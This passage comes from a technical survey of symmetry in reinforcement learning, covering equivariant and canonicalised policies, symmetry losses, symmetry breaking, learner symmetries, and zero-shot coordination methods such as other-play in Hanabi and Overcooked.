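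For continuous states and actions, the theorem replaces the number of states and actions with the number of small balls needed to cover the quotient spaces. It assumes that rewards and transitions change smoothly and that every symmetry except the identity moves every state. The cart-pole's mirror symmetry violates the last assumption because it doesn't change the state in which the cart is centred and the pole is upright and still.

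The ring experiment used canonicalisation instead of an equivariant network. The program rotated each game so that the goal was always in the same cell, and an ordinary network learned from the rotated games. *Eq.Bot* (2025) uses the same idea to make existing robot policies equivariant without changing their architecture. The table shows the average number of steps to convergence over ten seeds.

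| Cells in the ring | Ordinary | Canonicalised | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 281 | 290 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 485 | 405 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1,444 | 617 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 3,016 | 997 | 3.0 |
| 35 | 6,207 | 1,351 | 4.6 |
| 40 | 177,334 | 2,157 | 82 |

If learning times followed the bounds, their ratio would equal the number of cells. The measured ratio is much smaller than that up to 35 cells and twice that at 40, where the ordinary learner nearly fails. The experiment supports the claim that symmetry saves more in larger problems, but not the predicted factor. The theorem concerns a learner that estimates every transition probability separately, and neural networks may behave differently.

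A second experiment, on Rubik's cubes, did include an MDP homomorphic network. With the cube's 24 rotations built in, this network solved 95% of 4 × 4 × 4 cubes and 81% of 5 × 5 × 5 cubes. Canonicalisation did about equally well, with 97% and 84%, while an ordinary network solved 62% and 43%. On 2 × 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 × 3 cubes, all three solved nearly every cube.

### Encouraging symmetry without enforcing it

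Data augmentation leaves the weights unconstrained, and so does a symmetry loss, a penalty for asymmetric behaviour. Yu, Turk and Liu (2018), in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, used such a penalty to make simulated characters walk more naturally. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + w\, \mathbb{E}\, \big\| g\,\pi(s) - \pi(gs) \big\|^2,$$

where the first term rewards good performance, $\pi(s)$ is the action the policy chooses in $s$, and $w$ sets the weight of the penalty. Both methods push the policy towards symmetry in the states that come up in training, but neither guarantees it anywhere.

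*Symmetry Considerations for Learning Task Symmetric Robot Policies* (Mittal, Rudin and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on four simulated tasks, including climbing onto a box and turning a cube with robot fingers. Augmentation gave the highest returns and the fastest learning. A larger $w$ made the policy more symmetric but slowed learning, because the two terms pulled the weights in different directions.

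Augmentation needed a correction to work this well. The learning algorithm divides an action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old policy, which collected the data. If the old policy was asymmetric, it may have given the mirrored action almost no probability, which makes the ratio very large. Mittal and colleagues solved this by dividing instead by the original action's probability under the old policy.

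The gap between soft methods and hard constraints varies from task to task. Van der Pol and colleagues found that their network learned Pong faster than networks trained with two forms of augmentation. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with pictures of toy ducks, augmentation nearly matched the equivariant network when the built-in symmetry was harmless. In *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid to walk at commanded speeds. Its average speed error was 16.4 cm/s without any symmetry method, 13.9 with a symmetry loss and 9.9 with an equivariant network.

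Nie and colleagues also compared the robot's joint commands in mirrored situations. The commands differed by 0.31 radians for the ordinary policy, 0.08 with the symmetry loss and zero for the equivariant network. With a soft method such as the symmetry loss, an observer has to measure how symmetric the policy is before relying on the symmetry.

A policy that can depart from exact symmetry has an advantage when the robot is not perfectly symmetric. Su and colleagues had a real four-legged robot stand on two legs and turn. The augmented policy succeeded in nine of ten trials and was more robust than the equivariant one. They attribute this to small differences between the robot's two sides that only the augmented policy could adapt to.

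### States that are their own mirror image

In a state that mirroring leaves unchanged, like the junction of the T-maze, an equivariant deterministic policy can only take an action that mirroring also leaves unchanged. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) states the general rule that an equivariant function's output is at least as symmetric as its input. In cart-pole, when the cart is centred and the pole is upright and still, an equivariant network gives left and right equal scores, so it can only pick between them at random.

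A humanoid standing with its feet together has the same problem. Abreu, Reis and Lau (2023) point out in *Addressing imperfect symmetry* that it can't lift only its left foot, because its state is its own mirror image and a symmetric policy would have to lift the right foot too. It can jump with both legs, but it lands in another symmetric state, and it never leaves such states unless something outside the policy disturbs it. The problem extends to nearby states, since a network's output changes gradually with its input.

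Soft methods can have similar problems. *Echo in the Steps* (2026) reports that a symmetry loss alone can lead a humanoid to hop with both legs at once. The paper adds a second penalty, for moving the legs in the same direction.

One remedy is to give the network an extra input that the mirror always changes. Su and colleagues and Nie and colleagues both use a clock that completes one cycle every two steps. Nie and colleagues represent its reading $\psi$ by $\sin\psi$ and $\cos\psi$, and the mirror changes the sign of both, which moves the clock by half a cycle. Sine and cosine are never both zero, so no combination of posture and clock reading is its own mirror image. From a symmetric stance, the robot can now lift its left foot at one clock reading, as long as it would lift its right foot from the same stance half a cycle later. The clock's starting point therefore determines which foot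 moves first, so an observer who knows only the robot's posture can't predict which foot that will be.

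## Do ordinary trained policies inherit the symmetries of their environment?

Most learning agents use networks with no built-in symmetry, so they can respond to mirrored states in unrelated ways. But if the environment and the training procedure are both symmetric, a robot is as likely to end up favouring its left leg as its right, though each robot may still favour one of them.

### Symmetry across training runs

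Let $\theta$ be the network's weights, together with any running averages that the training algorithm keeps. In each round, the agent collects experience $D_t$ and an update rule $U$ produces new weights, $\theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t, D_t)$. Suppose that the following conditions hold for every member $g$ of a group:

1. The environment is symmetric, so $g$ preserves the transitions, the rewards and the probability of starting in each state.
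2. The network can represent the transformed version of each of its policies. Transforming the weights to $g\theta$ gives $\pi_{g\theta}(ga \mid gs) = \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$.
3. The random initial weights $\theta_0$ have the same distribution as $g\theta_0$.
4. Updating commutes with the transformation: $U(g\theta, gD) = g\,U(\theta, D)$.

Then, for every set $\Pi$ of policies, the policy $\pi_T$ at the end of training satisfies

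$$\Pr(\pi_T \in \Pi) = \Pr(\pi_T \in g\Pi),$$

where $g\Pi$ contains the transformed versions of the policies in $\Pi$. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, prove this for networks that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. An agent generates its own data, which adds a step to the proof.

The proof is by induction. Suppose that $\theta_t$ and $g\theta_t$ have the same distribution, as they do at the start. An agent with weights $g\theta_t$ does in each mirrored state what an agent with weights $\theta_t$ does in the original. Since the environment is symmetric, the agent with weights $g\theta_t$ collects experience distributed like $gD_t$. Its new weights are therefore distributed like $U(g\theta_t, gD_t) = g\theta_{t+1}$. But $g\theta_t$ has the same distribution as $\theta_t$, so a round of training that starts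 from it also produces weights distributed like $\theta_{t+1}$. So $\theta_{t+1}$ and $g\theta_{t+1}$ have the same distribution.

If every run ends with the same policy, that policy must be equivariant, but if runs end with different policies, only their average has to be. For example, suppose a robot in the T-maze with equal rewards at both ends keeps an estimate of the return from each turn at the junction, with both estimates starting at 0. It takes the turn with the higher estimate, flips a coin if they are equal, and then replaces that turn's estimate with the return it got. After the first trip, one estimate is 0.81 and the other is still 0, so the robot takes the same turn on every later trip. Half of all such robots always turn left and half always turn right, so their average policy is symmetric even though no single robot's policy is.

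An observer who knows only the maze and the learner should give each turn a probability of 1/2. After watching one trip, the observer can predict all the others. But if the program breaks ties by taking the first action on its list, the second condition fails and every robot turns the same way.

### The symmetries of the learner

The theorem covers only transformations that both the environment and the learner respect. The learner's network, initial weights and training algorithm determine which ones it respects.

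In a fully connected network, every number in one layer affects every number in the next. The first layer multiplies the input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. If we rotate the input by a matrix $R$ and replace $W$ with $WR^{-1}$, the result is the same, because $(WR^{-1})(Rx) = Wx$. Plain gradient descent preserves this match. For a single example, it changes $W$ by $-\eta\,\delta x^\top$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\delta$ is a column of error signals from the later layers. With the rotated input, the new weights are

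$$WR^{-1} - \eta\,\delta (Rx)^\top = (W - \eta\,\delta x^\top)R^{-1},$$

because $R^\top = R^{-1}$ for a rotation. If the initial weights are independent draws from the same Gaussian distribution centred on zero, $W$ and $WR^{-1}$ are also equally likely at the start. The learner therefore respects every rotation of the input.

Adam, a widely used training algorithm, doesn't always rotate its step when the gradient is rotated. It divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so its first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the learning rate, $\eta$. If the gradient for two weights is (1, 0), the step has length of about $\eta$. If we rotate the gradient by 45 degrees to (0.71, 0.71), both weights move by about $\eta$, and the step is 41% longer. If we instead swap the two coordinates or change their signs, the step changes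 in the same way as the gradient.

A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, note that its training respects shifts of the image if the edges wrap around. It doesn't respect arbitrary permutations of the pixels, because the filter combines neighbouring pixels and scrambling separates them. If we scramble every training and test image in the same way, a fully connected learner does just as well on average, but a convolutional one loses the local patterns its filters detect.

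| Learner | Transformations it respects | Transformations it need not respect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, gradient descent, Gaussian initial weights | Rotations, permutations and sign changes of the inputs | Stretching some inputs more than others |
| Fully connected, Adam, independent and symmetric initial weights | Permutations and sign changes | Other rotations |
| Convolutional, gradient descent | Shifts with wrap-around | Arbitrary permutations of the pixels |

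These are symmetries of the learner, which Abbe and Boix-Adserà distinguish from symmetries of the network. Rotating the input of a trained fully connected network usually changes its output. The learner's symmetry means only that training on rotated data would have been as likely to produce the correspondingly rotated network as training on the original data was to produce the original network.

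Suppose a robot learns to reach a charger at the centre of a circular arena. Its network receives two coordinates and outputs a velocity along each axis. Every rotation about the centre is a symmetry of the environment. With gradient descent and Gaussian initial weights, the trained policies as a group have no preferred direction. With Adam, the theorem covers quarter-turns and some reflections but not a turn of 45 degrees, so robots trained this way could approach the charger more directly along the axes than along the diagonals.

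How the state is encoded for the network also matters. If the network in the six-cell room has one input per cell, set to 1 for the robot's cell and 0 for the others, the left-right mirror permutes the inputs, and all three conditions on the learner can hold. If the network instead receives a single number from 1 to 6 for the cells A to F, the mirror swaps 1 with 3 and 4 with 6 but leaves 2 and 5 alone. No rotation, permutation or sign change of the input does this, so the usual argument for the second condition fails.

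### Problems that a symmetric learner finds hard

A learner's symmetries also have consequences when the environment doesn't share them. Suppose one of 100 buttons opens a door, and the learner respects every permutation of the buttons. It therefore needs the same number of presses on average, whichever button works. Trying each button once, in any fixed order, takes 50.5 presses on average across the 100 possible working buttons, and no strategy does better, so this learner needs at least 50.5 presses on average whichever button works. A learner whose initial weights favour button 37 would do better if that button works, but a symmetric learner can't favour it without evidence.

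The same reasoning applies to learning from labelled examples. If a symmetric learner can learn a target from certain data, it can learn every transformed version of that target from the transformed data. It therefore needs enough examples to tell these versions apart, even if only one of them occurs in practice.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has $d$ inputs. In each example, one input is 1 or −1, the rest are 0, and the label is the value of the nonzero input. After fewer than $d/2$ examples, more than half of new examples use an input that has always been 0. Changing that input's sign leaves the training data unchanged but reverses the right answer. A learner that respects sign changes is therefore wrong half the time on these examples, and at least a quarter of the time overall. Adding up the inputs would give the right answer every time, but the learner is no more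 likely to learn this rule than one that also flips the signs of inputs it has no data on.

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved more generally that for every rotationally invariant learner, there is a problem in which the label depends only on whether one input feature exceeds a threshold, yet the number of examples the learner needs grows at least in proportion to the number of features. For a method that searches for relevant features, that number grows only logarithmically.

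Ng also compared two versions of logistic regression, a classifier that weighs and adds its inputs. One penalises the sum of the squared weights, which rotations preserve, and the other the sum of their absolute values, which rotations can change. Both learned from 100 examples in which only one input mattered. As Ng added irrelevant inputs, up to a total of 1,000, the first version's error rapidly approached 50%, while the second version's stayed low.

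The gap can be wider for neural networks. Li and colleagues consider images of random numbers, labelled by whether the first or second half has the larger sum of squares. A fully connected network trained by gradient descent from Gaussian weights needs at least on the order of $d^2$ examples, while a two-layer convolutional network needs a number that doesn't depend on $d$. Adam has fewer symmetries than gradient descent, and the proven gap for it is smaller. To distinguish two adjacent white pixels from two separated ones, a fully connected network trained with Adam needs at least about $d/10$ examples, while the number for a convolutional network again doesn't depend on $d$.

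Abbe and Boix-Adserà measure how different a target's transformed versions are. For a target function $f$, they define

$$\mathcal{C} = \sup_h\, \mathbb{E}_g\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_x[f(gx)\,h(x)]\big)^2\Big],$$

where $h$ ranges over functions whose average square is 1. If $\mathcal{C}$ is small, no single guess $h$ correlates well with most versions of the target. Their theorem concerns gradient descent with random noise of size $\tau$, a step size of $\eta$ and a cap of $R$ on the network's gradients. If the inputs' distribution is symmetric, the probability that the learner beats the error of always answering 0 by at least $\epsilon$ after $T$ steps is at most

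$$\frac{\eta R \sqrt{T\,\mathcal{C}}}{2\tau} + \frac{\mathcal{C}}{\epsilon}.$$

Suppose there are 100 inputs, each 1 or −1 at random, and the target is the product of a particular ten of them. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten inputs, and $\mathcal{C}$ is one divided by that number. If $\eta R = 2\tau$ and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, a fully connected network with symmetric initial weights needs over four trillion steps for an even chance of success.

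These bounds don't transfer directly to agents, because they assume a fixed input distribution, and the last one also assumes that the distribution is symmetric. An agent's policy affects which states it sees, and Abbe and Boix-Adserà acknowledge that real data are typically not symmetric.

### Lopsided gaits in symmetric bodies

Walking robots are a good test of whether ordinary policies inherit symmetry. Mirroring a robot's body swaps the numbers that describe its left and right limbs and changes the signs of others, such as its sideways velocity. Adam works the same way under these swaps and sign changes, so a robot trained with Adam and a fully connected network can come close to meeting the theorem's conditions. We should then expect left- and right-footed versions of a lopsided gait equally often.

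Abdolhosseini, Ling and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Symmetric Locomotion*, trained simulated walkers with and without methods that encourage symmetry, five times each. They shifted one leg's motion in time to match the other's as closely as possible, then compared the angle and speed of the left and right hips over a stride. A score of 0 means the two legs move identically. Without any symmetry method, a two-dimensional walker scored 1.06 and a three-dimensional one 2.16. The best symmetry methods lowered these scores to 0.16 and 0.19.

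Lopsidedness didn't always reduce reward. The ordinary three-dimensional walkers ended training with a higher average return than those trained with any of the symmetry methods. On a harder course of stepping blocks, however, the ordinary learner failed to make progress in any of the five runs.

A lopsided gait doesn't prove that the policy is asymmetric. Abdolhosseini and colleagues point out that if a robot starts with one foot in front, an equivariant policy can keep that foot in front indefinitely, since it would keep the other foot in front from the mirrored pose. In their three-dimensional task, a network with exact symmetry built in scored 0.58, worse than the 0.19 of a network trained with a symmetry loss. To test the policy itself, we have to compare its actions in mirrored states.

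When Su and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to turn while standing on two legs, the ordinary learner developed a staggered stance in all three runs, with the right foot in front in two and behind in one. This result fits the theorem but is only weak evidence for it, because three fair coin flips give a two-to-one split three-quarters of the time. The stance made the robot shake, and the policy worked in simulation but failed on a real robot. Su and colleagues think such gaits exploit errors in the simulator's model of ground contact.

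Ordinary training can also produce nearly symmetric behaviour. *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026) describes a simulated, muscle-driven human body that learned to sprint without any reward for symmetry. In all five runs it covered between 98 and 101 metres in ten seconds, and its legs moved symmetrically. The arms were less symmetric and varied more between runs. According to the paper, the legs moved symmetrically because a symmetric gait is mechanically better at top speed. If the arms matter less for speed, many arm movements earn nearly the same reward, and which one the policy learns can depend on chance.

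A network can also represent mirrored states similarly without acting symmetrically. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) compares DQN, an algorithm that learns Q-values, with PPO, which adjusts action probabilities directly. The researchers gave trained cart-pole networks 500 random states and their mirror images. Internal activity was more similar for mirrored pairs than for random pairs in DQN's networks, but not in PPO's. DQN's networks showed the same effect in Pong, but only slightly. A plausible reason is that mirrored states have the same optimal values once we swap the actions, whereas a policy has to tell them apart to push the cart in opposite directions.

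### Lopsided experience

The theorem requires symmetric starting states as well as symmetric rules. In Su and colleagues' work on a door-opening robot, the physics of the doors was symmetric, but an ordinary learner that practised only on right-handed doors, and so lacked symmetric starting states, opened almost no left-handed ones. Another ordinary learner, which practised on both kinds, opened them at similar rates.

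Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, call this distributional symmetry breaking: some situations are more common in the data than their transformed versions, even if the right response transforms correctly. Photographs of coffee mugs are an example, since the handle is usually at the side. To measure the imbalance, they randomly transform half of a dataset and train a classifier to tell the transformed half from the original. If the data are symmetric, the classifier can do no better than guess. If an orbit has $r$ members with frequencies $p_1, \dots, p_r$, the best possible accuracy is

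$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \min\left(\frac{1}{r},\, p_i\right).$$

For a robot whose doors are 90% right-handed, this gives 70%. The test revealed strong imbalances under three-dimensional rotation in several standard datasets of molecules, materials and everyday objects.

An agent can also create such an imbalance itself. Abdolhosseini and colleagues note that the policy determines what data the agent collects, so one of several possible behaviours can quickly crowd out the others. In the T-maze, a robot that always turns left records only left-hand trips, and the classifier could reach 75% accuracy on them. If we pool the trips of many separately trained robots, left and right balance out and the accuracy falls to 50%. So we can't tell from one robot's experience whether the maze, the learner or chance made it turn left.

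Correcting the imbalance isn't always an improvement. A handwritten 6 looks much like an upside-down 9, so randomly rotating digits makes the two hard to tell apart. Lawrence and colleagues also prove that in linear regression, data augmentation can increase the error even when the right answer doesn't depend on orientation. This can happen when the model has many parameters relative to the data and a feature that depends on orientation is strongly correlated with one that doesn't. In their experiments, symmetry methods helped on some imbalanced datasets but not on others.

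### Reordering and renaming options

Reordering or renaming the options in a list also transforms the input to an agent built on a language model. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the agent will still choose the same option, even though the options themselves haven't changed.

A language model, usually a kind of neural network called a transformer, learns to predict text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Abbe and Boix-Adserà note that training a transformer respects permutations of the tokens if its initial weights are independent draws from one distribution and it receives no information about the tokens' positions. But a language model needs that information because word order changes meaning, and it usually predicts each token only from earlier ones. Exchanging the first and second options is therefore not a symmetry of the learner, and the training text isn't symmetric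 under it either. A model could prefer whichever option comes first, even on average over many training runs.

Renaming is different because the learner may be symmetric under it. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token. If these numbers start as independent draws from one distribution, swapping "A" and "B" throughout the training text is a symmetry of the learner under Adam. The text isn't symmetric, however, since "A" is also a common English word and usually labels the first item in a list. If models trained this way prefer "A" on average, the preference must come from the text. If two labels played interchangeable roles in the text, neither would have an advantage across training runs, but a single model could still prefer one because the two labels started with different numbers.

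We can remove a model's dependence on order by averaging its choice probabilities over every order of the options, which means 24 orders for four options. We could instead average over only the four orders we get by repeatedly moving the first option to the end. Each option still appears in each position once, but the average may change if we rearrange the original list in some other way.

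## What do symmetries predict when agents trained separately must coordinate?

A lone robot in the T-maze loses no reward by always turning left or always turning right. Suppose instead that two robots get a reward only if both turn the same way. Training can settle on left or right by chance, so robots that trained together agree, but robots from different runs disagree half the time. An observer can predict that agents will do well with their training partners and badly with agents from other runs, without knowing which way any of them turns.

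Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a partner the agent has never trained with. In self-play, an agent trains and plays with copies of itself. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they receive its payoff, which is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they get nothing.

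Players who train together settle on one of the nine levers that pay 1.0. Players from separate runs choose the same one only one time in nine, so they average about 0.11. They would get 0.9 every time if both pulled the 0.9 lever, but players trained by self-play never choose it.

The symmetries of this game are the permutations of the nine equal levers. These nine form one orbit, and the 0.9 lever is alone in its own. Without shared labels, players can't agree on a particular member of the larger orbit. If each pulls the 0.9 lever with probability $p$ and otherwise picks one of the nine at random, they can expect

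$$0.9\,p^2 + \tfrac{1}{9}(1-p)^2.$$

This is about 0.11 at $p = 0$, 0.9 at $p = 1$, and never higher than 0.9 in between. But if the odd lever paid less than 1/9, guessing among the other nine would be better, so being unique isn't enough to make a lever the best choice.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to focal points, options that people choose because they stand out. If exactly one equilibrium is alone in its orbit, it is the focal point. If several equilibria are each alone in their orbits, the players must also agree on which one stands out most.

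### Other-play

Hu and colleagues' general setting is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Several agents act at once and share one reward, but each sees only its own observations. An agent chooses its actions based on its history $\tau$ of observations and actions. A symmetry $\phi$ of a Dec-POMDP relabels states, actions and observations so that

$$P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = P(s' \mid s,a), \quad R(\phi(s),\phi(a)) = R(s,a), \quad O(\phi(o) \mid \phi(s),\phi(a)) = O(o \mid s,a).$$

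Here, $a$ is the joint action of all agents, and $O$ gives the probabilities of their observations. Each starting state must also be as likely as its image under $\phi$. These conditions extend those for an MDP automorphism to cover observations, but $\phi$ relabels actions the same way in every state.

Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected return $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, instead maximises

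$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big],$$

where $\phi$ is equally likely to be any of the symmetries, and $\phi(\pi^2)$ does in each relabelled history what $\pi^2$ does in the original. In the lever game, a pair that always pulls lever 3 scores 1.0 in self-play but only 1/9 under this objective, because $\phi$ moves the partner's choice to a random member of the orbit. A pair that pulls the 0.9 lever scores 0.9 under both.

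Training works as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random symmetry for each agent independently.
2. Each agent sees and acts in a version of the game relabelled by its own symmetry.
3. An ordinary learning algorithm updates the policies using the shared reward.

The objective transforms only one agent, while the procedure transforms both. The two are equivalent because applying the same symmetry to both agents doesn't change their return:

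$$\mathbb{E}\,J(\pi^1, \phi_2(\pi^2)) = \mathbb{E}\,J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_1\phi_2(\pi^2)).$$

Since the symmetries form a group, $\phi_1\phi_2$ is also a uniformly random symmetry, and it is independent of $\phi_1$.

### Results in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own, and give a limited number of hints about colours and ranks. The highest score is 25. The five colours are interchangeable, so the game has $5! = 120$ colour symmetries (*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2022).

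Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three random seeds. Two of the methods also trained agents to predict whether their own cards were playable.

| Method | Score within a run | Score between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

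In one pair of separately trained self-play agents, one agent hinted at the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took this to mean it should play its second. Other-play discourages conventions that depend on a particular colour. It still permits arbitrary conventions that treat all colours alike, and one agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Card prediction uses no symmetries, yet it helped more than other-play did on its own, so incompatible uses of colour can't fully explain why the agents fail to coordinate.

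Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two of the agents. The members averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents from other runs, so an agent that coordinates well across runs may still coordinate poorly with people.

Separate developers would also write different code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, using 11 implementations of other-play in Yokai, another cooperative card game. Agents from separate runs scored 4.89 on average if they shared an implementation and 4.85 if they didn't. This result covers only competent implementations, since the researchers had discarded another 11 that did poorly even in self-play.

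In two-player Hanabi, agents from separate training runs now score up to about 24.45 together, nearly the same as agents from the same run. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) achieved this in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* without giving the learner any symmetries. They used ordinary self-play with a large entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices random, and then had the trained agents always take their most probable action. With a bonus one-fifth as large, agents from separate runs scored only 15.45.

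With a large enough bonus, an idealised form of training provably reaches the same equivariant policy from every starting point. The proof assumes exact gradients, infinitely small steps and a separate parameter for each action in each history.

A large bonus can also prevent agents from learning a good policy. In one of Forkel and colleagues' examples, Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or off as a signal to Bob. They gain 10 points if Bob names the animal correctly and lose 10 if he doesn't. Strangers don't know what the light means, so Alice does better to show Bob the animal for a 3-point penalty, and training with a large bonus finds this solution. If the penalty is 8 points, showing the animal can still earn them a net 2, but the bonus makes Bob's answers too random during training for this to be worthwhile, so Alice learns to end the game and gain 1 point.

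### Ties that other-play leaves

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows that other-play can itself produce incompatible agents. In its example, two players choose between two levers in each of two rounds. They get 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. They see each other's first choice before the second round.

The players can only guess in the first round. If they choose the same lever, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they have to guess again, because nothing determines which of them should switch. Either convention has an expected return of 0.5, but if one player repeats after a match and the other switches, their expected return is −0.5. Relabelling the levers leaves both conventions unchanged, so other-play does not favour either. Treutlein and colleagues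 suggest that ties like this may explain part of the gap in Hanabi between other-play's scores when agents from the same training run are paired and when agents from different runs are paired.

The label-free coordination game makes the problem precise. Each developer receives the same Dec-POMDP with randomly assigned labels, trains a team and enters one of its members in the game. The task is to find the learning algorithm that does best if all the developers use it. Other-play is not always optimal, because it may give one developer a "repeat" policy and another a "switch" policy.

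Their solution is to train several policies with other-play, give each one a score that doesn't depend on labels, and keep the policy with the highest score. They prove that this is optimal if the scoring function breaks every tie consistently. In their experiments, a neural network with fixed random weights computed the scores, and choosing among 32 policies gave nearly optimal results when agents from separate runs were paired.

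Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless reject this as a solution to zero-shot coordination, because developers who share a random scoring function have agreed on an arbitrary convention, which the problem is meant to rule out. A preference for repeating successful actions would be more natural. They propose allowing developers to share general ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds, and concede that the boundary is vague.

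### Symmetries that preserve only good returns

Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, widen the class of transformations instead. An expected return symmetry may change the transitions and rewards, as long as it turns good policies into equally good ones. Let $\Pi^*$ be the policies with the highest self-play return among those that choose each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ sets how random they are. The expected return symmetries are the relabellings $\phi$ for which

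$$\phi(\pi) \in \Pi^* \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi^*.$$

The randomness ensures that the policies also visit situations that perfect play would avoid. Every symmetry of the Dec-POMDP is an expected return symmetry, but some expected return symmetries are not symmetries of the Dec-POMDP. Suppose two players get a reward of 1 immediately if both choose A, 1 a step later if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Without discounting, A and B are equally good, so separate runs may settle on different ones, and agents from those runs would get nothing when paired. Swapping A and B is an expected return symmetry but doesn't preserve the transitions, so a prediction based only on ordinary symmetries would miss this failure.

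The example also shows two weaknesses of the wider class. With a discount rate of 0.9, B would be worth only 0.9 and the swap would no longer qualify. The players could also get 1 every time by agreeing to take the earlier reward, but other-play with the swap treats A and B as interchangeable, so its expected return is only 0.5.

To find these symmetries, Muglich and colleagues train a pool of policies by self-play and freeze them. They then choose two actions to swap and train a neural network to relabel the observations so that the transformed policies score as highly as possible. The training objective also encourages the transformations to undo themselves when applied twice and to work in combination. The transformations that best preserve the return then replace the known symmetries in other-play.

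In Hanabi, each agent's search tried 64 action swaps and kept 11 transformations. The table compares groups of five agents.

| Training | Score within a run | Score between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| Other-play with all 120 colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| Other-play with 11 learned transformations | 23.74 | 21.64 |

The wider class therefore accounts for many coordination failures that the colour symmetries do not. But the size of the improvement depends on the learning algorithm, since Hu and colleagues already reached 22.07 with colour symmetries and card prediction. Predictions from the wider class also require more information, because an observer can derive the colour symmetries from the rules of Hanabi but has to train agents to find the learned transformations.

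The evidence is weaker in Overcooked V2, a game in which cooks with different information prepare orders together. The learned transformations raised the average score of agents paired across training runs from 6.74 to 15.8, but the score of agents paired within a run fell from 162 to 28. The gap narrowed mainly because agents became worse at playing with the partners they had trained with. The method also can't resolve the choice between "repeat" and "switch" with two levers, because no fixed relabelling of actions and observations turns one into the other.

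### Agents that share a language

Agents built on language models share information that the label-free problem excludes. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked such agents to write programs that would play well with unfamiliar partners. Each agent had up to two hours to revise its program and could test it only in self-play. The table compares the best of these agents with other-play in three settings.

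| Setting | Other-play, within / between runs | Coding agent, within / between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Yokai, nine cards, perfect memory | 6.6 / 4.8 | 7.5 / 7.3 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Overcooked V2, the kitchen used by Muglich and colleagues | 122 / 4 | 138 / 137 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Overcooked V2, a kitchen where partners must form a convention during play | 121 / −3 | 174 / 172 (Claude Fable 5.1) |

In two-player Hanabi, the coding agents that were given no instructions about conventions scored only about 19.5 when paired with agents from other runs, well below agents trained with a large entropy bonus.

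These results are consistent with the argument from symmetry, because separate runs of a language model start with the same learned preferences and may break ties in the same way. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that shared knowledge may help. Simple memorisation is unlikely to explain the coordination, since GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard kitchens and the agents also coordinated in new ones. Programs written by models from different companies also often worked well together.

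Shared language doesn't always help agents coordinate. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested mostly older models on a version of the cat-and-dog game. Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" to mean a cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog, and each described its choice as natural. Renaming the signals "red light" and "blue light" changed how often some models chose the safe option, even though the payoffs stayed the same. Giving the agents a shared set of written coordination principles led them to choose the safe option consistently.

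### Interchangeable teammates

Symmetries can also swap players. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) consider teams whose members all receive the same payoff and whose interchangeable members use the same strategy. They prove that if no small change to the shared strategies raises the payoff, no single member can raise it by switching to any other strategy.

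If all $n$ players are interchangeable, the argument is short. Suppose that everyone uses strategy $s$, and that one player could raise the payoff $u$ by switching to $t$. If everyone instead uses $t$ with a small probability $\varepsilon$, the payoff changes by approximately

$$n\varepsilon\,\big[u(t,s,\dots,s) - u(s,s,\dots,s)\big].$$

This is positive, so a small shared change would have raised the payoff, which contradicts the assumption that none does.

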